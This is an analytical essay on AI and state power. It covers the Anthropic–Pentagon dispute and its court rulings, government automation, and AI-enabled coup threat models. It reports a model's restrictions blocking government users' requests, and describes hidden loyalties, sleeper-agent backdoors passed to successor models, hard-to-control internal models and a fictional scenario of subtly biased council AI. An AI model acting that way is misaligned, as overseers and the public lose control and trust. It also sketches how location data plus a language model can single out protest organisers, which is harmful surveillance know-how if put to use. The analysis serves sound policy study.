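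Iran, too, was held back more by how slowly it put AI to use than by the age of the AI available to it. By January 2026 it could have downloaded Chinese open-weight models only months behind the frontier, though sanctions would have made it hard to get enough chips to run them on everyone's messages. It had first bought FindFace in August 2019, but more than six years later it still seems to have had no nationwide facial recognition system.

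Police files could help settle the question. If most of the people who organised the first strikes were already on watchlists, faster matching might have stopped them. Otherwise, the police would have needed a system that could predict who the organisers would be. Researchers could test such a system on messages from before 28 December, but they would also need to run it on messages from quiet months, because a model that finds the organisers in December but raises as many alarms in an uneventful June would have been of little use.

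Russia may offer an easier test because its regions did not all get facial recognition at once. *Russia is deploying a network of total surveillance*, from the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, reports that the technology spread from 14 Russian regions in 2020 to at least 68 by September 2025, though Ukraine is at war with Russia and is not a neutral source. If protest fell sooner in the regions that got the technology first, after allowing for wealth and city size, that would be much better evidence than the national decline in arrests.

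## Who controls the leading models in the United States

An American company that rents out a frontier model can set conditions on its use. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes", and when Anthropic would not give way, the government tried to cut the company off from all federal work and from every military contractor. American agencies can already watch citizens quite closely without breaking the law, so "all lawful purposes" could include some of the surveillance Anthropic wanted to rule out.

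### What agencies can collect without a warrant

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's past movements from a phone company. But agencies can often buy similar records from data brokers, which gather locations from phone apps and online advertising and sell them to marketers, investors and governments. Government lawyers argue that *Carpenter* limits what officials can force a company to hand over, and that an agency may buy whatever is openly for sale. The Supreme Court has not ruled on this argument.

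Two of the buyers are Pentagon agencies. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it bought phone location data from inside the United States, and that its staff had searched it five times in two and a half years. The NSA confirmed in a letter that Wyden published in January 2024 that it buys records of Americans' internet traffic, which show who connected to what but not the content. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never voted on it.

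Police also share records of where people drive. Cameras from the company Flock Safety photograph passing cars for thousands of police forces, and its software recognises number plates, colours and bumper stickers. Officers can usually search these records without a warrant. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, examined more than 12 million searches from December 2024 to October 2025 and found that over 50 agencies had run hundreds of them in connection with protests.

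Immigration and Customs Enforcement has gone furthest in combining such data. It pays the software company Palantir for ImmigrationOS, which helps officials choose whom to deport. The news site 404 Media reports that the agency has also bought a tool that uses AI to search social media and another that shows which phones were in a given area. The agency mostly targets foreigners, but the phone location data also covers citizens.

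Suppose a city has two million phones, and 10,000 of them are present at each of three demonstrations. If people attended at random, about 50 phones would be at both of any two demonstrations (10,000 × 10,000 / 2,000,000), and probably none would be at all three. If 500 phones were at all three, their owners must be committed protesters or people who live or work nearby. An analyst could remove the second group by checking which phones are in the area on ordinary days. This step needs only a database. A language model could then read 100,000 words by or about each of the 500 people to work out who does the organising, for about $18 in total at the DeepSeek price used earlier.

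The law allowed each of these purchases at a time when nobody could have read all the results. What counts as lawful also depends on who decides. For years the NSA collected records of most Americans' phone calls with the approval of a secret court. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorised the programme. Under a contract for "all lawful purposes", the NSA could have used AI on those records until that ruling, because its own lawyers thought the programme was legal.

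### The contract and the deadline

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how the dispute began. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic got a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

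Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two exceptions. It could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The exceptions depended on the Pentagon honoring them, or on someone inside reporting a breach.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Under Secretary of War Emil Michael that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". In a later public statement he cited the purchase of records of Americans' movements and browsing. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill people without supervision.

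Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it. He said that if Anthropic did not accept the new terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over companies that make products needed for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later remarked that these threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

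Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. This would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer, for example, from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

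Officials obeyed very quickly. The federal personnel office blocked Claude, and the State Department told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic". More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract, writing "we are very close here".

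### The injunction and the August ruling

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and legal challenges under each go to a different court, so Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington on 9 March. In San Francisco, Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's boycott and one of the two designations on 26 March, 27 days after the announcements. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers by lawful means.

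On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had not given the company a hearing first. Hegseth had called Anthropic arrogant and sanctimonious in his announcement. In his four-page memorandum, the only official justification, Michael said that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

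Lin also found the security argument very weak. Michael had written that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. When Anthropic showed that it had no access to deployed models, the government argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a future version. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before using it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It also admitted that accepting the new terms would not have prevented Anthropic from poisoning a model.

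Government lawyers responded to the point about testing in July, telling Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them like hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*, Associated Press). This is a fair description of the technology, since a test can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations, but it applies equally to OpenAI's and Google's models.

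Anthropic lost one claim that is important for presidential power. It had argued that no law allows a president to order every agency to drop a supplier, but Judge Lin held that the company had not shown that Trump clearly lacked this authority. She stopped the agencies from carrying out the order because it was retaliation, so a president who gave the same order without hostile language and for a plausible reason might well succeed.

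After her ruling, Michael wrote that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. This was true because the designation under the second law was still in force. The administration was also divided. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported on 3 September that a senior Pentagon official had reaffirmed the blacklist despite remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

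### The case in Washington

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, had refused in April to suspend the second designation. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

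On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Much of the decision depended on the wording of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The older law in Lin's case requires the danger to come from an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 law covers any person who might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its use. The majority gave those last two words their neutral dictionary meanings, so a company with good intentions can still be a supply-chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

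| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Supply-chain security law of 2018 |
| Source of the danger | An adversary who sabotages or subverts | Any person who manipulates, whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unconstitutional | Justified by urgency, and harmless in any case |
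| Outcome | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Anthropic can't interfere with models once they are deployed, but the majority had a better answer to this point than Michael's memorandum did. The Pentagon has to replace its models regularly, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", and Anthropic decides through training what each new version will refuse to do. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, notes that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one such case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

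The Pentagon also cited a conversation about a military operation, in which an Anthropic executive asked a contractor how it had used Claude. According to press reports in the court record, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the conversation raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to that use of Claude.

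Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive, because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage". Otherwise any contractor that openly enforces its own terms would be a national security threat, and whichever company replaces Anthropic will know what happens to those that refuse. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic, agrees with her in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It argues that the ruling turns a defence against foreign spies into a way to pressure American suppliers.

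The courts' views of the Pentagon's motive can be reconciled, because each fits a different part of the affair. Hegseth tied his threat of 24 February to a contract term, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view. Anthropic's refusal of that term explains why the Pentagon would drop Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military. Lin's explanation of that attempt is much more convincing.

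On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary of war "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In late November Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the beginning of December 2026, Lin's ruling protected Anthropic's business with other agencies and its contractors' unrelated work, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling kept Claude out of the Pentagon.

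### Who should set the limits

The government's supporters see the dispute as a question of democracy, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Trump wrote that the decision on how the military fights belongs to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operations. The D.C. Circuit's majority said the constitution leaves it to the president and the secretary of war to weigh the risks of new weapons against the risks of going without them.

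An officer who plans an operation around a model also needs to know that it will work. If each supplier set its own rules for using its models in war, the army's options would depend on which company had won the last contract and who ran that company. Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that courts may examine claims about national security, and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he thinks a company may not sell the military something essential and keep control over lawful uses of it.

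Anthropic agreed with more of this than the insults suggest. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. In his view, a company that declines to sell for one purpose has no veto over that purpose, because the buyer can go elsewhere. Hegseth himself had said the Pentagon had many vendors to choose from. Anthropic also claimed to know better than the Pentagon where its model fails, which is the usual reason manufacturers limit how customers use their products.

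The democratic argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. An elected government acts for its citizens when it fights a foreign army, but elections restrain it less if it can use surveillance of those citizens to weaken its opponents. Still, a company is a poor guardian of citizens' privacy because it can change its policy, be sold, or need the money. Congress is the obvious body to decide whether agencies may use AI to analyze location data they have bought, but it has had a bill on these purchases since 2021 and has not passed it.

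Most of the outsiders who filed briefs in the case supported Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's docket lists briefs for the company from 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. It lists one for the Pentagon, from Thayer. The briefs are not a representative sample of opinion, because they come from people who feel strongly enough to pay lawyers.

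### What the rivals agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's post. According to OpenAI's published account, the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but the contract refers to existing laws and policies on surveillance and on human control of weapons. Within days, after criticism from staff and others, OpenAI added a clause that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and specifically mentions purchased personal data.

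As written, this covers much of what Anthropic had asked for. The Pentagon may have objected less to the limits than to a supplier claiming the right to impose them. The clause has gaps. Its limit on "intentional" surveillance doesn't protect Americans whose data an agency picks up while looking for somebody else, and the NSA would need a separate agreement. OpenAI planned to run the models on its own cloud systems and have its engineers take part, which might let it notice misuse that Anthropic could not have seen. Amodei told his staff that these protections were "safety theater".

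Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted "all lawful use" for classified work. Google followed in April, The Information reported. Its contract reportedly states that the military should not use Google's models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives the company no right to veto lawful decisions. Such a limit records what the parties intend but does little to stop a later official with different intentions.

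The Pentagon still needed months to replace Claude. In June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). It had planned to finish by the end of August, but Claude was part of many systems, including Maven, the Palantir platform the military uses to sort intelligence. On 6 October the Korean news site iNews24 (2026), relaying a BBC report, wrote that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The time needed to adopt a new model therefore protects the existing supplier as well as delaying the customer. For about seven months the Pentagon could not easily do without Claude, and Anthropic had much more influence than it did afterwards.

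### Models the public could not use

Meanwhile, Anthropic itself gave the government a lead over the public. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company did not put it on general sale. Instead, under Project Glasswing, it gave access to about fifty organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could repair flaws before attackers found them.

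Government agencies were among those who got access. Anthropic briefed senior officials before the release, and Amodei met White House staff on 17 April. News reports in Lin's court record describe the NSA and NASA starting to use Mythos at about that time. NASA had cut off at least some access to Claude only weeks earlier. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was apparently using Anthropic's most powerful model while the Pentagon was telling one court that the company was too dangerous to deal with.

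This lead was short. On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rates as almost equal to Mythos Preview. In the meantime, ordinary customers could buy OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had made a similar jump in hacking ability in April.

Then an order of 12 June took Fable 5 and a newer model, Mythos 5, offline. Fable 5 had been available to customers for three days, and they did not get it back until 1 July. Anyone who still had access in those 19 days held a lead over everybody else. That would be much too short a time to build a surveillance system, but long enough to break into a political party's computers, or to search for weaknesses in a rival's software and keep them for later. The interruption also shows how insecure rented access is, since a newspaper that had moved its work to Fable 5 would have had to switch to an older or rival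 model overnight.

By the autumn the larger gap was between the companies and everyone else. On 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could release them safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

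Keeping a dangerous model from the public may be reasonable, since anyone who can buy it can also misuse it. But while this protects the public from such misuse, it also makes them more dependent on the few people who still have access. Published comparisons of American and Chinese models, or of closed and open-weight ones, omit the gap between withheld and public models because nobody outside the companies can test the withheld ones. If officials get access and citizens do not, the government's lead over the public will be longer than the roughly three months that separate the best products on sale from the best open-weight models. If officials do not get access either, the companies have a lead over the government.

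### Courts, contracts and competition as checks

Lin's first injunction took less than a month and probably saved Anthropic a good deal of business, but the rest of the litigation was still unfinished nine months after the designation. Most published estimates put the lag between leading and following models at under seven months, so a company could win such a case after its model had gone out of date.

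The courts also decided only a small part of the dispute. They considered whether the government may punish a company for refusing, but neither ruled on whether the Pentagon may use AI to search purchased data about Americans. No citizen was a party to either case. People usually wouldn't know that an analyst had examined their movements, and to sue, they would normally have to show an American court that the government had harmed them.

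Contracts worked as a check for as long as the Pentagon needed Claude. A company can write a contractual limit in weeks, while Congress has spent years on a law about data brokers. But the customer can refuse to renew, and in this case the company could not see whether the Pentagon kept to the terms. A refusal that the developer has trained into the model is harder to ignore, because it applies each time somebody types a request, but the D.C. Circuit treated this kind of refusal as manipulation.

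Competition helps the public in one way and hurts it in another. It gives people several good models, so that losing one is a nuisance rather than a disaster. But a government that wants a model without limits needs only one willing supplier. If there are *k* suppliers and each refuses with probability *q*, independently of the others, all of them refuse with probability

q^k

If four suppliers decide independently and each has an 80% chance of refusing the government, all four will refuse only 41% of the time, or 6% of the time if each has a 50% chance. Since February 2026 their decisions have not been independent, because every supplier has seen what happened to Anthropic when it refused. Even if all the companies refused, agencies could still download an open-weight model, so a refusal matters most for long and difficult tasks such as hacking.

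Anthropic's experience also suggests how a president could gain an AI lead over other officials. In August 2025 the company agreed to supply Claude to all three branches of government through a central purchasing agency that answers to the president. The agency suspended Anthropic's models on its shared platform the same day Trump gave his order. If judges and members of Congress get their AI this way, the president they are supposed to check could control their access to it. They would be better protected if they bought it themselves.

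Companies control the leading models, while the government has the data and the power to punish. In February 2026 the government could not build a substitute for Claude and had to go to Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic had no tax records or phone locations to search, and no police to act on the results. A government can buy the models it lacks from a willing company, as the Pentagon did, or try to take them from an unwilling one. Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to take them but chose the supply-chain designation instead, so the courts never had to decide whether the act would let a president force a company to remove a model's restrictions.

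## Ruling with fewer officials and soldiers

A government that buys a frontier model can use it in place of staff. Today the model might answer taxpayers' questions or draft regulations, and one day it might control robots that do the work of soldiers. A ruler with such tools needs fewer officials and soldiers, who have long been a check on rulers because they can refuse an order, delay it or tell a journalist.

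This check depends heavily on numbers. Suppose an unlawful order needs the help of n people, and each has a probability q of refusing or leaking it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is

(1 − q)^n

If each person in a plot has an independent 1% chance of refusing to go along, a plot that needs ten people holds together 90% of the time, one that needs 100 holds together 37% of the time, and one that needs 1,000 almost never does. Real officials watch what their colleagues do, so their decisions aren't independent, but copies of an AI model are far more alike. A thousand copies given the same order will nearly all obey or nearly all refuse, so using them in place of 1,000 clerks replaces 1,000 separate decisions with roughly one.

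Schneier on Security's *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025) points out that a new president's orders often have no real effect until public servants, whom it calls "ballast", change what they do. If AI did their work, a president could change the government's behaviour at once.

### What governments have automated so far

The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service, cut its staff well before AI could do their work. It lost 31,273 people, or 30% of its workforce, between January 2025 and January 2026, according to the federal technology news site FedScoop. In May 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that an "AI boom" would make up for part of the loss. But 42% of the agency's IT staff left or had to move to other jobs, including many of the people who would have built and run the AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress,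 found that several units had cut staff who supported AI, FedScoop also reported.

GAO counted 126 AI applications that the IRS had in use or under development in June 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts*. Only 49 were in use, 18 of them for tax compliance and fraud detection, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Chatbots and voice bots handled 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season, but that figure doesn't show how many users got the answer they needed. When the IRS feared a backlog in 2026, it moved almost 1,200 employees into the division that serves taxpayers, which more than 11,000 had left, according to The Tax Adviser's *TIGTA*. The IRS's inspector general plans a separate audit of how the staff cuts have affected the agency's work (TIGTA, 2026).

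The rest of the federal government shows a similar pattern. Agencies have replaced 20,600 of the people who left under its deferred resignation programmes, according to Newhouse (2026), *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) responded that about 85% of those who left had not been replaced, which implies roughly 137,000 departures. OPM's own inspector general listed staffing losses among the agency's top management problems, according to Federal News Network's *OPM staffing losses are still straining agency operations, watchdog finds* (2026). The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, does run nearly 200 AI agents autonomously, according to Konkel (2026), *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*. But these figures suggest that the federal government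 has mostly left jobs empty rather than given them to AI.

The United Arab Emirates plans to start by automating government work, and to keep its staff. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that within two years half of the government's sectors, services and operations would move to "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks by itself. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* reports that the government will judge ministers partly on how fast they adopt it. In May the cabinet approved a list of services for the first phase and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees, according to Dubai Media Office.

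The government has since launched four agents, including one for procurement and one for tax audits, according to Dubai Protocol. In September the cabinet approved an adviser system of 32 AI assistants. The system analyses laws and policies and follows up on how ministries carry out the cabinet's decisions, according to Al Amir in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*.

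The cabinet approved an overall strategy only on 25 November, seven months into the two years. Two days later the government named the first 17 companies that would take part, as Gokulan, in *UAE's next AI leap*, reported. An AI assistant for the public is due in March 2027. In October, Dubai was still preparing to assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 government bodies, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026). The strategy aims to halve the time that government operations take, but it is too early to know whether it will, or how many decisions the agents will make without an official.

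Chinese local governments and police forces have also announced many installations of DeepSeek, but there is little information about the results. In all three countries, AI has so far replaced few of the people who might refuse a ruler's orders.

### Watching the officials who stay

A ruler can weaken officials without replacing them. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot fully observe what their officials want or do. AI is making officials easier to observe. States collect more data on them than they used to, and AI can combine records that once sat in separate systems. Illiberal leaders can then find and punish disloyal officials in large numbers. Nagawa concludes that the laws protecting civil servants need updating.

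The best-known American example is unconfirmed. In April 2025, two unnamed people told Reuters that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team led by Elon Musk, was using AI to search at least one agency's communications for hostility to President Trump (*Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on U.S. federal workers, sources say*, 2025). A longer version of the story, KSL's *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say*, names the Environmental Protection Agency and reports that Trump appointees had told managers there about the monitoring, which covered apps such as Microsoft Teams. The privacy group EPIC (2025) opened an investigation but still called the surveillance "alleged". The warning to managers may have made staff more careful even if nobody used the software.

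Such monitoring needs little new legal authority or money. According to Just Security, American agencies are allowed to monitor their staff's work devices, and for some purposes are required to. Until recently, nobody could read everything these devices recorded. At the DeepSeek price used earlier, a model could read 5,000 words a day from each of two million federal employees for less than $4,000 a day.

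How much this helps a ruler depends on how officials resist. AI should help most against leaks, because usually only a few people have opened a given document and computer logs show who they are. An official who describes the document to a journalist in a park is harder to catch. Delay is harder to prove than a leak, since stalling can look like careful work. Software can identify one slow official by comparing their speed with that of colleagues, but this doesn't work if the whole office slows down together.

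A ruler doesn't need to detect open refusal, so its effect depends on whether the ruler can find someone else to do the job. An official who refuses can hope that a human replacement will refuse too, or will take months to learn the work. If AI can take over by the next morning, refusing is still dangerous for the official but achieves much less.

China's best-documented tools of this kind, the Xinjiang app and the Shanghai prosecutors' model, give superiors an advantage over their own officials, who cannot inspect the system used to judge them. Neither tool requires China to lead other states in AI.

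### How AI could make a coup easier

The research group Forethought has published the fullest account of what could happen if AI replaced most officials and soldiers, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In it, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider AI that is better than top human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons. In April 2025, they thought such AI was far beyond existing models but might plausibly arrive within five or ten years. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but very few in mature democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect one another to do the same.

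One danger is AI that is loyal only to the head of an institution. In one example, an army facing a foreign threat rushes to buy robots that replace soldiers. The developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. The robots may then obey an illegal order that soldiers would have refused.

A model could also have a hidden loyalty. It would seem to serve the army or ministry that uses it while secretly working for somebody else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. If the company's AI also builds its next models, it can pass the loyalty on to them until one of them controls weapons. Researchers have already trained crude "sleeper agents" that conceal their goals. In 2025, though, putting a hidden loyalty into a leading model would have taken a lot of technical work, and somebody would probably have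 noticed. An executive whose engineers were all obedient AI systems could have them do that work, with no human engineers there to notice.

The third danger is exclusive access, where only a small group can use the most capable models. The group could use them to hack military systems, search for legal loopholes or plan a campaign against its opponents, even if the army had no robots. The paper argues that access will probably narrow as models become more dangerous and AI takes over the researchers' jobs. Executives and heads of state could then demand unrestricted use for themselves.

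A lead of a few months matters more to some of these dangers than to others. A ruler hardly needs a lead to have loyal AI, since a president can replace a clerk with a year-old model if it can do the clerk's job. A long lead over other states might even reduce this danger, because a country that is far ahead has less reason to rush robots into service.

Hidden loyalties require a lead over the people who check the models. Suppose the auditors' tools are seven months behind the plotters', and the army takes 24 months to put a model to use. By month 7, the auditors will have tools as good as those used to hide the loyalty. If they have kept a copy of the model and can still examine it, they then have 17 months to check it again before the army uses it. The plotters can hide loyalties better in newer models, but they can't change the copy the auditors kept.

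Exclusive access to a model is a lead over officials and the public, so the months between its first use inside a company and its release matter most here. Forethought argues that once AI speeds up AI research, that delay could produce an enormous gap in capability. A group that can break into an army's computers also doesn't have to wait for a ministry to adopt AI.

A ruler could also gain power without robots or a sudden coup. Governments rarely use many of their legal powers because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour could let them use these powers selectively against opponents. For example, a ruler might want to audit the taxes of 50,000 people who gave money to the opposition. If each audit took 40 hours, the work would occupy about 1,100 auditors for a year, and any of them might ask who had drawn up the list. If AI did most of the reading, a few dozen people could handle the rest.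 This requires much less advanced AI than a robot army does, and tax agencies are already buying tools for audits.

### Project Fortress

Hadshar also wrote a longer scenario for the career advice group 80,000 Hours. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar stresses that the companies in the scenario are made up and that events could go many other ways.

In the scenario, an American company called Apex AI builds a model in 2029 that matches human scientists at AI research. Competitors, including some in China, reach the same point within months. The US government fears China will overtake it and puts all American AI development under a secret Oversight Council, known as Project Fortress. Apex uses its early lead to get three of the council's nine seats, and also supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers.

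By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue and many people have lost their jobs. Only people with connections to the council or the big companies can use the best models. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox AI, but the council's economic models predict collapse if he does, so he drops the idea. The council's AI systems are subtly biased towards Apex, and weaker models can't detect the bias. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger are mostly using older Apex and Paradox models, whose answers favor it. By 2035 the American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated, and a few executives shape every major decision.

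| Step | Lead it requires |
|---|---|
| Apex automates AI research first | A few months over other companies |
| The government merges the AI projects | None, only a fear of losing the lead over China |
| AI companies pay most federal taxes | None, but AI has to do many people's jobs |
| The public gets only limited models | A lead over the public, created by restricting access |
| Nobody detects the bias in the council's AI | A lead over officials and auditors |
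| The American economy triples while others stagnate | Years over other states |

The last step is the hardest to believe. If the economy tripled between 2029 and 2035, it grew by about 20% a year. At 2% a year, tripling takes 55 years. Other countries might well fall behind such growth, but it is unclear why China would stagnate, since Chinese companies had automated AI research only months after Apex. China might have far fewer chips, for example, but the scenario doesn't include a reason.

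The events inside the United States don't depend on that step, but they do depend on Apex using a lead of a few months to gain council seats that it keeps after others catch up, much as American presidents kept their nuclear powers after the Soviet Union got the bomb. They also depend on the president having no independent adviser. Paradox wants the merger, so it has no reason to expose Apex's bias. A third supplier or a good open-weight model could have given the president a second opinion.

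The executives end up with more power than the president, so a government that centralises AI to strengthen itself may give power to its AI supplier.

### Reasons to doubt it

Armies and ministries adopt technology slowly. The United Arab Emirates has a two-year deadline, strong backing from the top and no elections to face, yet it still took seven months to approve a strategy. The IRS lost the staff it needed to use AI. Forethought replies that war or the threat of war could force armies to move faster, and that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If a few battalions means 2,000 soldiers, that is less than half a percent of an army of 450,000, so robots could become dangerous long before they replaced most soldiers. But the coup would still fail unless the remaining soldiers stayed out of it. Slow adoption is a good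 reason to expect no robot coup in the next few years, but a weaker reason to expect that governments won't use AI for hacking or selective tax audits.

AI models might also refuse unlawful orders. If a developer could make a model do this reliably, it might be a better check than people are. A ruler can dismiss officers until he finds one who will obey, while every copy of a model should give about the same answer. However, some company employees already use versions with few safeguards, and a plotter at the top of a company could demand one. Refusal also works poorly when the law is unclear. In a constitutional crisis, a court may say an order is illegal while the president insists it is legal, and the model has to obey one of them. A plotter could also divide the work into tasks that each look innocent.

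Rivals may catch up before anyone can use a lead. On recent figures, the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading models, and merging American companies wouldn't stop Chinese developers from publishing open-weight models. These models help an opposition party that needs legal advice or a second opinion on the budget, but they help less if the government runs a million copies of a model and the party can afford only a thousand. Rival states' closed models don't help the opposition unless somebody sells it access.

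A ruler who relies on AI also depends on the people who build it. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud among the Emirates' partners. The Emirati strategy would keep at least 90% of the agentic systems on secure government infrastructure, which makes it harder for a supplier to switch them off. But the government would still need new versions, repairs and engineers, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how hard a supplier can be to replace. So a ruler who uses AI may depend on a few companies instead of thousands of officials. Those companies can refuse more effectively than a clerk can, but the ruler has fewer people to threaten or bribe. With open-weight models, a ruler would no longer depend on the companies but would still need engineers.

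Hadshar adds that power-seekers may hesitate to use AI for a coup if they can't be sure that it pursues the goals they give it, because it might turn on them afterwards.

Better tools can also help a free society. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* (2025) is very critical of DOGE, but argues that a different administration could use the same technology for good. Officials who stall can block a lawful programme that people voted for as easily as they can block an abuse of power. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) use the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that liberty survives in a "narrow corridor" between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. AI could push a country out of the corridor by giving the state too much control, or by letting companies and others with powerful AI undermine the state's legitimacy. On this view, a democracy that refused to use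 AI could end up unable to enforce its laws against a company like Apex.

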